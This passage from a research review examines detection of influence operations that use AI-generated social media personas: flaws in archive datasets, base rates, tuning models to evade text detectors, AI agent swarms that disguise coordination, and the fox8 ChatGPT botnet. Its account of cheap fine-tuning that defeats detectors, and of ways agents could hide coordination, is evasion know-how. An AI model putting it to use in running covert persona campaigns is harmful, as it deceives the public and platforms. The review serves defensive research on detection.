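The campaigns vary widely in size. Together they contain about 15,400 operation accounts, and more than 60% of these come from three campaigns, one each from the UAE, Russia and Iran. Another Russian campaign has five accounts. An average over all accounts therefore mostly reflects those three campaigns, while an average over campaigns gives the five accounts as much weight as the 3,658 in the UAE campaign.

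A more serious problem is that the two groups were sampled differently. Seckin and colleagues had complete timelines for the operation accounts but only parts of the controls' timelines. Operation accounts average about 1,300 posts, and control accounts about 43. A detector could separate many of them just by counting posts, and it would fail when used on complete timelines. Researchers can trim the longer histories, as Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) did in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* by keeping at most 100 random tweets per account. Trimming reduces the difference in the number of posts but not in the time they cover, since 100 tweets drawn from several years still look different from 43 written within a few days. Seckin and colleagues suggest choosing operation accounts and controls that were active over similar periods.

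They also measured how much of each campaign's activity the controls share:

| What the campaign's accounts used | Median share also found among controls | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 31% | 3% (Iran, third set) | 73% (Venezuela, second set) |
| Days on which they posted | 44% | 15% (Egypt and UAE) | 84% (Ecuador) |
| Accounts they mentioned, answered or reposted | 17% | 3% (Iran, third set) | 58% (Catalonia) |

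The third Iranian set has the worst-matched controls. Its operation accounts posted from 2011 to 2019, but its controls cover only 2014 to 2016 and used almost none of the same hashtags. A detector could score well on that set just by recognising differences in year or topic. Operation accounts that never used hashtags may have no proper counterparts among the controls, and very popular hashtags bring unusually active users into the control group.

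Some of the controls are probably not genuine either. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a fake account that uses #crypto. The search for matching controls would pick up spammers promoting cryptocurrency, who may well run their own networks of fake accounts. If a detector flagged these spammers, the test would count a correct finding as an error. Other studies still treat the labels as correct. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025), for example, treats every control account in one of the Russian sets as uncoordinated.

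### Only the operations that someone caught

Archives contain only operations that were noticed, which can make detectors look better than they are. For example, there might be 2,000 fake accounts, half of which copy and paste their posts. The platform looks for copied text, catches those 1,000 accounts and releases their data. A detector that also relies on copied text might find 90% of the accounts in the archive but only 10% of the rest. Its detection rate across all 2,000 accounts would then be 50%, but researchers could not calculate this from the archive because it omits the other 1,000 accounts.

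Twitter's own descriptions suggest that something like this happened. In early 2019 Twitter added 418 accounts to its archive that it could not definitively attribute to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Most appeared to come from Russia, and Twitter said that much of their behaviour "mimics the activity of prior accounts tied to the IRA". Such similarity is a sensible reason to suspend an account, but a researcher who later finds that these accounts behave like earlier agency accounts has partly rediscovered Twitter's reason for including them. Not every label is circular in this way, since some investigations began with a tip from another company, and the first list of agency accounts came out of a major inquiry.

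The labels also contain mistakes. Twitter withdrew 14 accounts from its original list of 2,752, partly because some might have been genuine accounts that the agency had hijacked. It later found that 228 of the 3,841 accounts in its first Russian release, about 6%, were more likely connected with Venezuela. The second error matters less for detecting fake accounts than for studying Russian tactics, because Twitter still considered those accounts part of an operation.

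Reddit's list of 944 accounts included those of at least one ordinary Russian, a digital artist in Omsk who posted about growing roses and a video game. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) found no link between the artist's connections and the agency's known infrastructure. It suggests that using three accounts and a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, had set off Reddit's automatic checks. Reddit removed four accounts from the list within a week, three of them the artist's. But the list had already spread, and Twitter restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose usernames matched names on it, including some that apparently belonged to real people with no obvious tie to Russia. When two platforms flag the same account, they may therefore be relying on the same mistaken evidence.

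Age is the archives' other major limit. The posts in the Seckin dataset end in 2020, and the consortium's October 2022 release came a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nearly all of this text came from people who wrote it or simple programs that copied it. The archives can show how human-run operations used language, and they are still a good record of office hours, shared applications and mutual reposting, but they cannot show how an operation behaves once a model does the writing. Anyone testing a detector on generated posts has to produce the posts and guess whether the operators would keep the same schedule and number of accounts.

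### From a test set to a million accounts

If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts were inauthentic, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 900 inauthentic accounts and 9,990 authentic ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Test sets hide this because they contain far too many fakes. Some have equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. Luceri and colleagues were more realistic, but in their four test sets operation accounts still made up between 2% and 20% of the total. The same imaginary detector would look very different depending on where someone tried it:

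| Population | Inauthentic | Genuine | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| Egypt and UAE test set of Luceri and colleagues | 625 | 2,500 | about 563 | 25 | 96% |
| Their Russian test set | 200 | 10,000 | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| The imagined platform | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The 8% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real base rate and it cannot be estimated from the archives. The detector would still help human investigators decide where to start, because one in twelve of the accounts it flags would be fake, compared with one in a thousand accounts picked at random. But it would be wrong far too often to justify suspending accounts automatically.

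For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one genuine account in 1,100. It is difficult to show that a detector is this good. At that rate, a test set with 2,500 controls would produce about two false flags, so the measured rate would depend largely on chance. The full set of 303,000 controls would produce about 270, which is enough to estimate the rate. But if one control in a thousand is really a spammer in a coordinated network, and the detector finds 90% of those, its false positive rate will appear to be 0.09% even if it flags no genuine people. Someone would have to investigate the flagged controls one by one, as Global Voices did with the artist in Omsk. The usernames and links are hashed, so researchers who read those accounts' posts still cannot look up who they were.

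## Four views on whether detection survives generated personas

The archives almost entirely predate generated text, so they don't show whether detection will survive it. Researchers have given four main answers. The first is that investigators can no longer rely on text. The second is that detectors can still use text if they judge whole accounts. The third is that investigators can detect an operation from the coordination between its accounts, whatever those accounts write. The fourth and most pessimistic is that AI agents will disguise their behaviour and connections as well as their words, so the evidence will have to come from platforms, model providers or proof of identity.

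### Giving up on text

Dawkins and colleagues argue that the detectors that work best on generated text depend on access to the model that wrote it or to known examples of its output. Some measure how probable each word of a post is according to a language model, and they are most accurate when that model wrote the post. Others are classifiers trained on labelled human and generated posts, and they need examples from the right model. An operator who tunes a model and keeps it private denies investigators both. Ready-made detectors need neither, but they did little better than guessing on tweets from tuned models.

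Tuning is also cheap. Dawkins and colleagues tuned four models on 800 tweets and again on 2,000. Each run took between ten minutes and three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26. They assumed an operator who wanted posts to sound like Twitter and wasn't trying to evade detectors, but the posts still became much harder to detect.

Investigators could try to tune a similar model themselves and train a detector on its output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this under generous conditions, with models that shared the same base and were tuned on the same collection of tweets, and the detectors still lost a good deal of accuracy. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because a real investigator would know much less about the operator's model. But the detectors' accuracy stayed above chance, so the related models must have had something detectable in common.

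The strongest evidence against this view would be a detector that catches posts from a private tuned model it has never seen while flagging very few genuine users. Dawkins and colleagues studied only single English tweets, and recommend combining text with account details and signs of group activity. Their results are therefore strong evidence against judging a short post by its words alone, but weaker evidence against using text at all.

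### Judging accounts instead of posts

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, blame poor training data for much of the failure. Many detectors learned from paraphrased posts, which poorly represent how a bot would behave in a real discussion. The researchers instead had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in particular threads, and trained detectors on the real and imitated replies. Averaging the scores across each account's messages then raised the AUC on a set of real bots from about 0.7 to nearly 1.

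Averaging over many posts can make detection much more accurate. Suppose a detector classifies 60% of posts correctly, whether a person or a model wrote them, and flags an account when more than half of the account's 100 posts look generated. If the errors are independent across posts, the detector will misjudge only 2% or 3% of accounts.

Real errors are not fully independent, though. A person who normally writes like a model may look suspicious in post after post, and averaging will only make the wrong answer seem more certain. Averaging can add up a weak signal, but it doesn't help a detector that does no better than chance, as was the case for the commercial detector GPTZero on the tuned tweets.

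Trokhymovych and colleagues also have a practical reason to keep working on text. Platforms have made it harder to collect data about accounts and their connections, but outside researchers can often still read the posts. Older detectors that relied on account and connection data also already struggle with bots that use language models.

Unlike Dawkins and colleagues, Trokhymovych and colleagues think operators are unlikely to tune models for impersonation at scale, because it takes too many resources. This is hard to accept given the prices Dawkins and colleagues report, at which a thousand separately tuned models would cost between $30 and $26,000. Trokhymovych and colleagues may be thinking of a model for each real person, which would also require enough of that person's writing. But an invented persona doesn't need its own model, because one community-tuned model can write for many personas.

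This view would be seriously weakened if tuned personas scored no higher than genuine community members, even over hundreds of posts. The experiment did not test this, because its imitations came from prompting and its real bots had revealed themselves in their own messages, at a time when generated text was less sophisticated. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may do much worse on today's advanced bots and suggest adding text from tuned models to the training data.

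### Looking for coordination

A third group of researchers largely ignores the wording of posts. An operation's accounts serve one goal, so at some point they have to push the same hashtag, promote the same article or reply to the same politician. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method for linking accounts that share almost any kind of trace, including images, reposts, hashtag sequences and timing patterns.

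*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind the method, which is that many people may share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time of one another unless they are coordinating. In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

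The chance of a coincidence depends on what people would have shared anyway. If two accounts each repost 20 of 10,000 posts at random, the chance that they share five or more is less than one in a billion. If they are fans of the same politician and each pick their 20 from the same 100 popular posts, the chance is more than one in three. The argument is therefore very strong when accounts share something obscure or act within seconds of each other, but weak when they share what everyone in their community is sharing.

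Language models do not necessarily remove these traces. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a campaign run by AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Agents given a list of their teammates formed denser ties and reposted more of the same material, almost as much as agents that regularly voted on a strategy. But their task was to promote a candidate and a hashtag, not to avoid detection. The simulation suggests that agents coordinate visibly by default, but it doesn't show whether they could hide their coordination.

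Personas also share equipment, such as the account farms, scheduling tools and proxy networks that Olejnik wants defenders to disrupt. Operators still need all of this equipment when they have a better language model, although outsiders can't see much of it.

The strongest evidence against this view would be a group of accounts that successfully spreads a claim while looking no more connected than genuine users with the same interests. Hiding the ties alone would not be enough, because a group can do that by doing almost nothing together, and such a group would barely be an influence operation.

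### Agents that vary everything

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect operators to try this. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

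Their argument starts with coordination detectors, which look for accounts too similar to be independent. Accounts in earlier operations were similar partly because the operations ran on rigid scripts or had to economise on staff. Agents can use each community's slang, post at irregular times and spread their activity over months. Operators might even train them to reproduce the statistical patterns of a genuine grassroots movement. A detector trained on real crowds would then be comparing the swarm with the behaviour it imitates.

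Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, backed by public audits, as the first line of defence. They expect attackers to adapt, but they do not conclude that outside observers will lose. They want detection to make large operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, rather than to stop every one. They also propose testing detectors on simulated swarms. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) built a simulator for this kind of work and ran it with up to 100,000 agents.

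The people behind these views overlap a good deal. Filippo Menczer of Indiana University co-wrote the swarms paper, as well as the papers presenting the coordination method of Pacheco and colleagues and the text detector of Trokhymovych and colleagues. Schroeder and Olejnik co-wrote a more recent paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). A researcher can sensibly work on all of these defences without being sure which will last.

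If public traces become fainter, private evidence becomes more valuable. Platforms can see logins and devices, and model providers can see operators' requests, which may reveal more than anything the operators publish. In one Russia-linked operation, the operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026). People reading the posts could not have seen that instruction. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, says AI companies have "unique insight" and should report on such activity regularly. OpenAI has since published evidence on two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026).

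This evidence is limited because a provider can watch only its own customers. Olejnik points out that covert operators have good reason to avoid a company's servers and run small models themselves. Some evidently still prefer the convenience of ChatGPT, but provider reports, like the archives, cover only the operations that someone caught.

The prediction that outsiders will lose the ability to detect these operations would look much weaker if independent researchers kept finding agent-run operations from public data alone. Evidence that nearly every discovery began with a tip from a platform or a model provider would support it, although this could also happen because researchers had lost access to the data.

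### Proof of identity

Another response is to make fake accounts harder to obtain. Schroeder and colleagues suggest wider use of passkeys (login credentials stored on a device) and cryptographic attestations, which let an account prove a fact about its owner without necessarily revealing who the owner is. They also mention reputations that carry over between sites, periodic repeat checks and small subscription fees. These measures are attractive because they don't depend on recognising a fake. If each account requires a different real person, an operator needs a thousand people to have a thousand personas, however good the language model is.

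In the same paper, Schroeder and colleagues say that proof of personhood is "no panacea". Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, so the researchers want people to be able to verify themselves and still post anonymously.

A more basic problem is that a verified person can post someone else's message. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call the organised form of this "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's app sends an instruction to thousands of supporters, and a language model writes each one a different post in something like their own style. The supporters approve the posts and publish them from their own accounts. Every account would pass an identity check, and nobody has invented a persona, but the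 audience doesn't know that one organiser is behind all the posts. The 50c writers who posted under their own names presented much the same problem, but a model can now supply the wording for thousands of people at once.

Kunst and colleagues point to commercial tools that already offer parts of this service. They take seriously the argument that such tools could help ordinary people who lack time, money or confidence in their writing. They think this argument would be credible only if participants could see who directed and funded the campaign and could substantially change the posts, and if small groups had access on similar terms. They judge that the commercial tools don't meet these conditions.

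Their main proposal is to regulate the organisations that run the apps, much as the United States regulates political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. These organisations advertise openly and recruit through app stores, so they should be easier to find than a covert network. That seems right for domestic campaigns, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to register. Kunst and Schroeder worked on both this paper and the swarms paper, so this one extends the earlier argument and is not an independent criticism of it.

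### Whether realism is what matters

All four views assume that convincing personas would make influence operations more dangerous, which is not obvious. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If operations mostly fail because few people see their posts, better writing may not help them much.

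Brandt's case only partly fits this objection. The Russia-linked operation had modest reach, but she considers the fake research institute it built more significant than the views its posts received. She concludes that AI is accelerating influence operations without wholly transforming them.

An operation can also matter without persuading anyone. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. They discuss the work in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview whose introduction describes Russian operations as trying to change what people talk about more often than what they believe. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the swarms paper, told City St George's, University of London, that the risk is shifting from persuasion to manipulating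 what people think is normal. A reader might reject every argument from a fake crowd and still overestimate how many people agree with it.

Operators can do some kinds of harm without winning followers on social media. A swarm that harasses one journalist has to reach only that journalist. False claims can also reach people through chatbots. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a fake video about a US Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026).

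For mass campaigns, however, the objection gives some support to researchers who look for coordination. An operator who needs reach has to boost posts, recruit real people or borrow an established audience, and each of these creates activity that someone might notice. A perfectly realistic persona with only a few followers could be impossible to detect, but it could also reach too few people to be worth detecting.

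### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a tuned model's writing differs slightly but consistently from that of the people it imitates. If it does, investigators should eventually be able to identify a fake persona from a long posting history, at least when they have suitable training data; otherwise, more posts will not help. The most informative experiment would test a detector on long histories from tuned personas and from genuine members of the same community, using a detector that had not been trained on output from the model that wrote the fakes.

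The views also differ on whether operators can easily fake timing. Software can post at any hour, so irregular posting should be easy for an automated operation. A believable routine is harder, because a persona has to react to events at plausible times for months. Operators also have a reason to make some accounts post at the same time, since a burst of activity can lead a platform's ranking system to show a post to more people.

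The hardest disagreement to settle is whether operators can hide coordination without losing its effect. A false consensus works because the same people see many accounts agreeing. If the accounts spread out across communities and months, they become harder to link, but each reader sees fewer of them. Schroeder and colleagues think persistent agents could overcome this by shifting a community's discussion gradually. Researchers who rely on coordination to detect operations assume that one subtle enough to escape them will usually be too subtle to achieve much. Testing that assumption would require an experiment that measures both an operation's influence and its visibility to detectors.

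## Does the writing still give a persona away?

Before language models, the writing often did give a persona away. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise posts from Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan operations aimed at the United States, using only the posts' publicly visible content. The data covered 7.2 million posts from 8,000 operation accounts on Twitter and Reddit, according to Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020). The researchers compared these with posts by politically engaged Americans and by average users.

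The classifiers examined posts that contained a link. Some cues came from the post itself, such as its timing, word count and whether the link led to a news site. Others came from comparing the post with what people were sharing at the time. In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues give the example of a local news story. An ordinary user sharing it might mention the mayor, while a troll in 2016 might have called out Hillary Clinton.

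In one kind of test, the researchers trained a classifier on a month of an operation's posts, then used it to look for the operation's new accounts in the following month. They ran 463 tests across five such tasks. In a Guardian article, *AI system detects posts by foreign ‘trolls’ on Facebook and Twitter*, Alizadeh put the performance at close to 99% for the Venezuelan campaigns, 90% or 91% for the Chinese one and around 85% for the Russian one. The posts the classifiers flagged generally did come from trolls, but the classifiers missed some troll posts. Some Russian accounts were hard to catch because they never discussed politics and instead played hashtag games or shared music downloads, possibly to build an audience.

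Classifiers scored lower the further ahead they had to predict, because the operations kept changing. In early 2016, for instance, Russian accounts often linked to far-right sites, but a year later their odd use of political sites stood out. The researchers found no set of cues that worked for every operation throughout the period. A classifier of this kind therefore needs recent posts from an operation that someone has already caught.

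Most of these cues concern what a post linked to or whom it mentioned, but other studies of the archives looked more closely at wording. *Still Out There* (2019) built classifiers for Russian trolls that used, among other things, how often an account wrote function words such as "the" and "of". Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker may leave out "the" or put it where a native English speaker wouldn't. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reached 98.5% accuracy on state-backed accounts by combining writing style with timing, profile details and the sources that accounts cited, and writing style alone also did well. *TrollMagnifier* (2021) studied 335 Russian troll accounts on Reddit and found that they were unusually likely to reuse one another's post titles.

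Alizadeh and his co-authors have a plausible explanation for why the content was so distinctive. Operations that try to shift a conversation need many posts, so they hire relatively low-skilled workers, often from outside the target country, and have to teach them what normal posts look like. Managers then probably judge everyone by the same targets, and both the training and the targets make the posts uniform.

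### What a fluent model removes

A language model removes almost all signs of a foreign writer, even without tuning. It learned English from an enormous amount of text, much of it by native speakers, so it puts "the" in the right place whatever language its operator speaks.

Verbatim copying is just as easy to remove. *TeleTwin* (2026) planted artificial campaigns in a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. A search for identical text found every campaign that copied and pasted, but when a model paraphrased the message for each channel, the search's AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Counting shared phrases still worked fairly well when the story contained distinctive names, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.63 for a small campaign. Any remaining similarity is between accounts, so nobody could find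 it by reading one persona's posts.

Odd links and mentions are harder to remove. A model tuned on a town's forum could learn that people there complain about the mayor and rarely about Hillary Clinton. But if the purpose of an operation is to promote a website the forum's members have never heard of, its personas have to link to that website, and the model can't make the real members do the same. Better writing would not have helped the Venezuelan accounts either, because they stood out by retweeting only certain people and topics.

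The uniformity that came from training and targets may also return in another form, because personas written by one model all share its statistical patterns, such as a slight preference for certain words or sentence lengths. Detectors of generated text look for these patterns, and they work very well on text from untuned models.

### Tuned tweets

Dawkins and colleagues measured how much of this signal remains after tuning. They collected 11,000 real tweets on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and generated 505,159 posts on the same topics. In the main comparison, one model summarised the topic and stance of each real tweet, and another wrote a new tweet from the summary. The real and generated tweets therefore covered the same topics and took the same stances, so a detector had to rely on how they were written.

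These are the results for GPT-4o before and after tuning on 2,000 tweets. Half the posts in each test were real, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who or what judged the posts | Untuned GPT-4o | Tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Classifier trained on posts from GPT-4o tuned on 800 tweets | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Classifier trained on posts from untuned GPT-4o | as in the top row | 50.5% |
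| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, a ready-made detector | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

No ready-made detector scored higher than 61% on any of the tuned models. The 250 human readers, recruited online, had a small advantage over guessing, and tuning took away most of it.

The linguistic analysis helps to explain the fall. Dawkins and colleagues compared generated and real tweets on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. Untuned GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis, meaning that its tweets nearly always had more of them than real ones, and 0.60 for length. After tuning, the scores were 0.05 and 0.08. The untuned model also used more hashtags than people did, but tuning overcorrected this, and the tuned model used fewer. Small differences like this are presumably part of what the 71.6% classifier detected.

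Tuning the models lowered classifiers' scores much more than training the classifiers on a related model's output did. Classifiers trained on other tuned models' posts scored between 60% and 69% on the tuned GPT-4o, compared with about 72% for one trained on that model's own posts. The 60% to 69% range is a best case, because all the tuned models had learned from the same collection of tweets.

The models learned from general tweets, so the figures could differ for a community-tuned model. Such a model might be harder to detect because it imitates a narrower target more closely, or easier because investigators could compare it with a narrower standard. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) found that detection depended more on how well a text suited its platform than on how well it suited a particular group of readers. If the same holds for tuned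 models, training on general tweets may already provide most of the protection against detection, and tuning on one community would mainly make the posts more convincing to its members.

The shortness of tweets probably doesn't fully explain this either. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors and had it write literary prose. Detectors flagged 3% of the results, compared with 97% when ChatGPT was only prompted to imitate the same kind of writing. Ready-made detectors seem to have learned the style of an ordinary chat assistant, which tuning replaces whatever the length of the text.

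### The gap in emotional tone

Pagan and colleagues were more optimistic about detection. For each of their nine models on X, Bluesky and Reddit, they trained a separate classifier to tell the model's imitations of users from real replies. When the models had only a description of the user, every classifier was at least 85% accurate. Accuracy fell by about ten points when the models had the best combination of examples, earlier posts and, for some models, tuning.

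The researchers then generated 20 candidates for each reply and kept the one that another program scored as most human-like. Detection accuracy still stayed above the 50% expected from guessing for every model, and the researchers reported an overall accuracy of 70–80%. Replies on X were the hardest to distinguish from human ones, and those on Reddit were the easiest.

The clues that gave the replies away changed as the replies improved. Emojis and hashtags were strong clues on X at first, but they mattered much less in the improved replies, where average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. A fixed list of telltale signs would have become outdated, but an investigator could still have found useful clues by retraining a classifier on fresh examples.

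Toxicity and emotion remained useful for detection throughout, and Pagan and colleagues call affective language "the clearest marker of artificiality". Differences in positive emotion persisted on X and Bluesky, and differences in negative emotion persisted on Reddit.

No single emotional tone marks machine writing, though. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, an untuned model's replies on X were more positive than people's, while in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote angrier and less joyful comments than the users it was imitating.

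Tuning on a community may close much of this gap. When Ghaffari and colleagues compared the mix of positive and negative posts in generated and real text, the difference was 0.30 for the untuned model and between 0.07 and 0.11 for their five community-tuned versions, where 0 is a perfect match. But this measures only the overall mix. A model can produce angry posts as often as a community does but direct the anger at the wrong things, much as the Gemini model in an earlier experiment matched a community's rate of sarcasm but used it in the wrong places. Such errors are still a cue, but a detector would have to interpret the conversation to use them.

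### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Two studies measured similar detection rates but describe them differently. Dawkins and colleagues call tuned models virtually undetectable in the real world, while Pagan and colleagues call generated replies clearly distinguishable from human ones. When Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's own posts, it scored 72% on the tuned GPT-4o and 80–84% on the tuned versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Pagan and colleagues' classifier scored mostly between 75% and 85% on the models that were hardest to detect, which include a similar Llama, before the selection among 20 candidates. The match is partly luck because the experiments differed in many ways, but both suggest that a classifier with the right training data is correct about three times in four.

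The dispute is about whether someone defending a platform could get that training data. Pagan and colleagues always had it because they generated the text themselves. Dawkins and colleagues think a real defender would not have it, and they are surely right when the defender is encountering a new operation for the first time.

Detection may become easier once some personas are caught. If a platform identifies 50 personas from other evidence, investigators could use their posts as labelled samples of the operator's model to look for the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues did essentially this when they used one month's trolls to find the next month's. The operator could respond by tuning a new model, which would cost very little at the prices in the earlier section.

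Later tests on tuned models gave similar results. For the *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues tuned the model Qwen3 on 5,000 examples of political replies on X. They then trained classifiers to label replies as human, prompted or tuned. They scored each group with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. In English, the best classifier scored 0.80 on prompted replies and 0.64 on tuned ones. In German, the scores were 0.83 and 0.69. Guessing would score about a third.

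A much simpler classifier that looked only at which words a reply contained still scored 0.78 on the prompted English replies, but just 0.50 on the tuned ones. A detector can identify prompted text by its vocabulary but has to combine weaker clues to find tuned text.

Detection also depends on the choice of model. In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) tuned models on about 91,000 tweets and found that detectors did worse on "uncensored" versions, from which volunteers had removed much of the safety training. Such models are also less likely to refuse a request and leave the refusal in the post, a mistake that exposed one of the first botnets known to use ChatGPT. When Tuck and Verma cleaned their data, they discarded 12% of the posts from the ordinary Qwen2 model but only 2% from its uncensored version. Some of the discarded posts contained stock chatbot phrases, while others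 were duplicates or too short to use.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was a poor sign of a bot. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

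Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, one of which was called fox8.news. A slip in the writing had provided the lead, but they used the shared links to identify the network. They collected every account in their search that linked to any of the three sites and found 1,140 bots, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The bots used stolen selfies and followed one another heavily.

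At the time, text detectors could not reliably separate the bots from people. Three years later, Trokhymovych and colleagues did much better, with their best detector reaching an AUC of 0.97 on new messages from their own collection of real and imitated replies. On fox8, which none of their detectors had seen in training, the best AUC was 0.72 for single posts and 0.99 for whole accounts.

The 0.97 should be read with caution because the detectors had trained on output from the same two models, which were prompted, not tuned. Dawkins and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy under similar conditions, before any tuning. The result shows that prompted imitations are easy to recognise even when they copy a particular user.

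The fox8 result is more impressive because the bots were real and unfamiliar, but they were still easy to detect. Their operators carelessly published ChatGPT's refusals, and there is no sign that they had tuned it.

The comparison with genuine users also favored the detectors. Yang and Menczer took their 1,140 human accounts from older datasets, with tweets written years before ChatGPT and not chosen to match the bots' subject. The detectors never trained on fox8, so they could not have learned from it to treat cryptocurrency as a sign of a bot. But promotional writing may look more machine-like than casual chat even when a person writes it, and genuine cryptocurrency enthusiasts would have been a harder comparison.

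### Adding up weak signals

How far averaging can help depends on how much signal there is in one post. Suppose that a detector's scores for human and generated posts form two bell curves of equal width. Averaging an account's scores over n independent posts makes both curves narrower by a factor of √n, while the distance between their centres stays the same. The AUC then becomes

AUC for n posts = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one post))

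where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For an AUC of 0.72, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.583. Multiplying by √20, or 4.47, gives 2.61, and Φ turns this into an AUC of 0.995.

With 20 posts per fox8 account, Trokhymovych and colleagues got about 0.97, which the formula predicts for only ten independent posts. Even using each bot's whole saved history, up to 200 tweets, did no better than the formula predicts for about 15 independent posts. The most likely reason is that a detector's errors on one account's posts are not independent. A correlation of about 0.05 between the scores of an account's posts would roughly produce this pattern.

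For the tuned GPT-4o, the best detector based on word probabilities reached an AUC of only 0.53 when Dawkins and colleagues had no access to the tuned model itself. The classifiers trained on other tuned models were right 60–69% of the time. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63 to 0.76 if their scores also form equal bell curves.

| Detector and text | One post | 20 independent posts | 20 posts as correlated as those of fox8 |
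|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of Trokhymovych and colleagues on fox8 | 0.72 | 0.995 | 0.97 (measured) |
| Best classifier trained on a different tuned model | 0.76 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Worst classifier trained on a different tuned model | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Word-probability detector without the tuned model | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The lower three rows are calculations that nobody has confirmed on real accounts, but they show how much small differences in the signal affect the share of personas caught. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts, the best of the three detectors for tuned text would catch about 80% of the personas, the next about 20%, and the word-probability detector about 2%.

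More posts from each account would not make the weakest detector reliable. It would need around 600 per account to reach an AUC of 0.97, even if the posts were independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between posts, an unlimited number would be worth no more than 20 independent ones, and the AUC would not rise much above 0.63.

The classifiers trained on other tuned models are more promising. An investigator could tune a roughly similar model, train a classifier on its output and apply it to whole accounts. This could work quite well, but none of these experiments had the long account histories needed to test it.

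Averaging also loses some of the evidence in a long history because it treats each post separately. It misses contradictions in a persona's life story, which community-tuned models are prone to produce. A careful reader or another language model could look for these contradictions without knowing anything about the model that wrote the posts. This check will probably work best against careless operations, since an operator can give the model a record of the persona's earlier claims.

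### When genuine users write with models

All these figures depend on the human writing used for comparison, and most of that writing is old. The real tweets in the Dawkins experiment date from before March 2022, and the Reddit messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues used date from 2018 or earlier. Using older writing was convenient, and perhaps deliberate, because it kept generated text out of the human examples. As a result, though, researchers mostly measured false alarms on people who could not have used ChatGPT.

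Many genuine users now let a model correct or write their posts, and averaging scores across their posts would only make them look more suspicious. On a platform where inauthentic accounts are rare, these users could easily outnumber the personas among the highest-scoring accounts.
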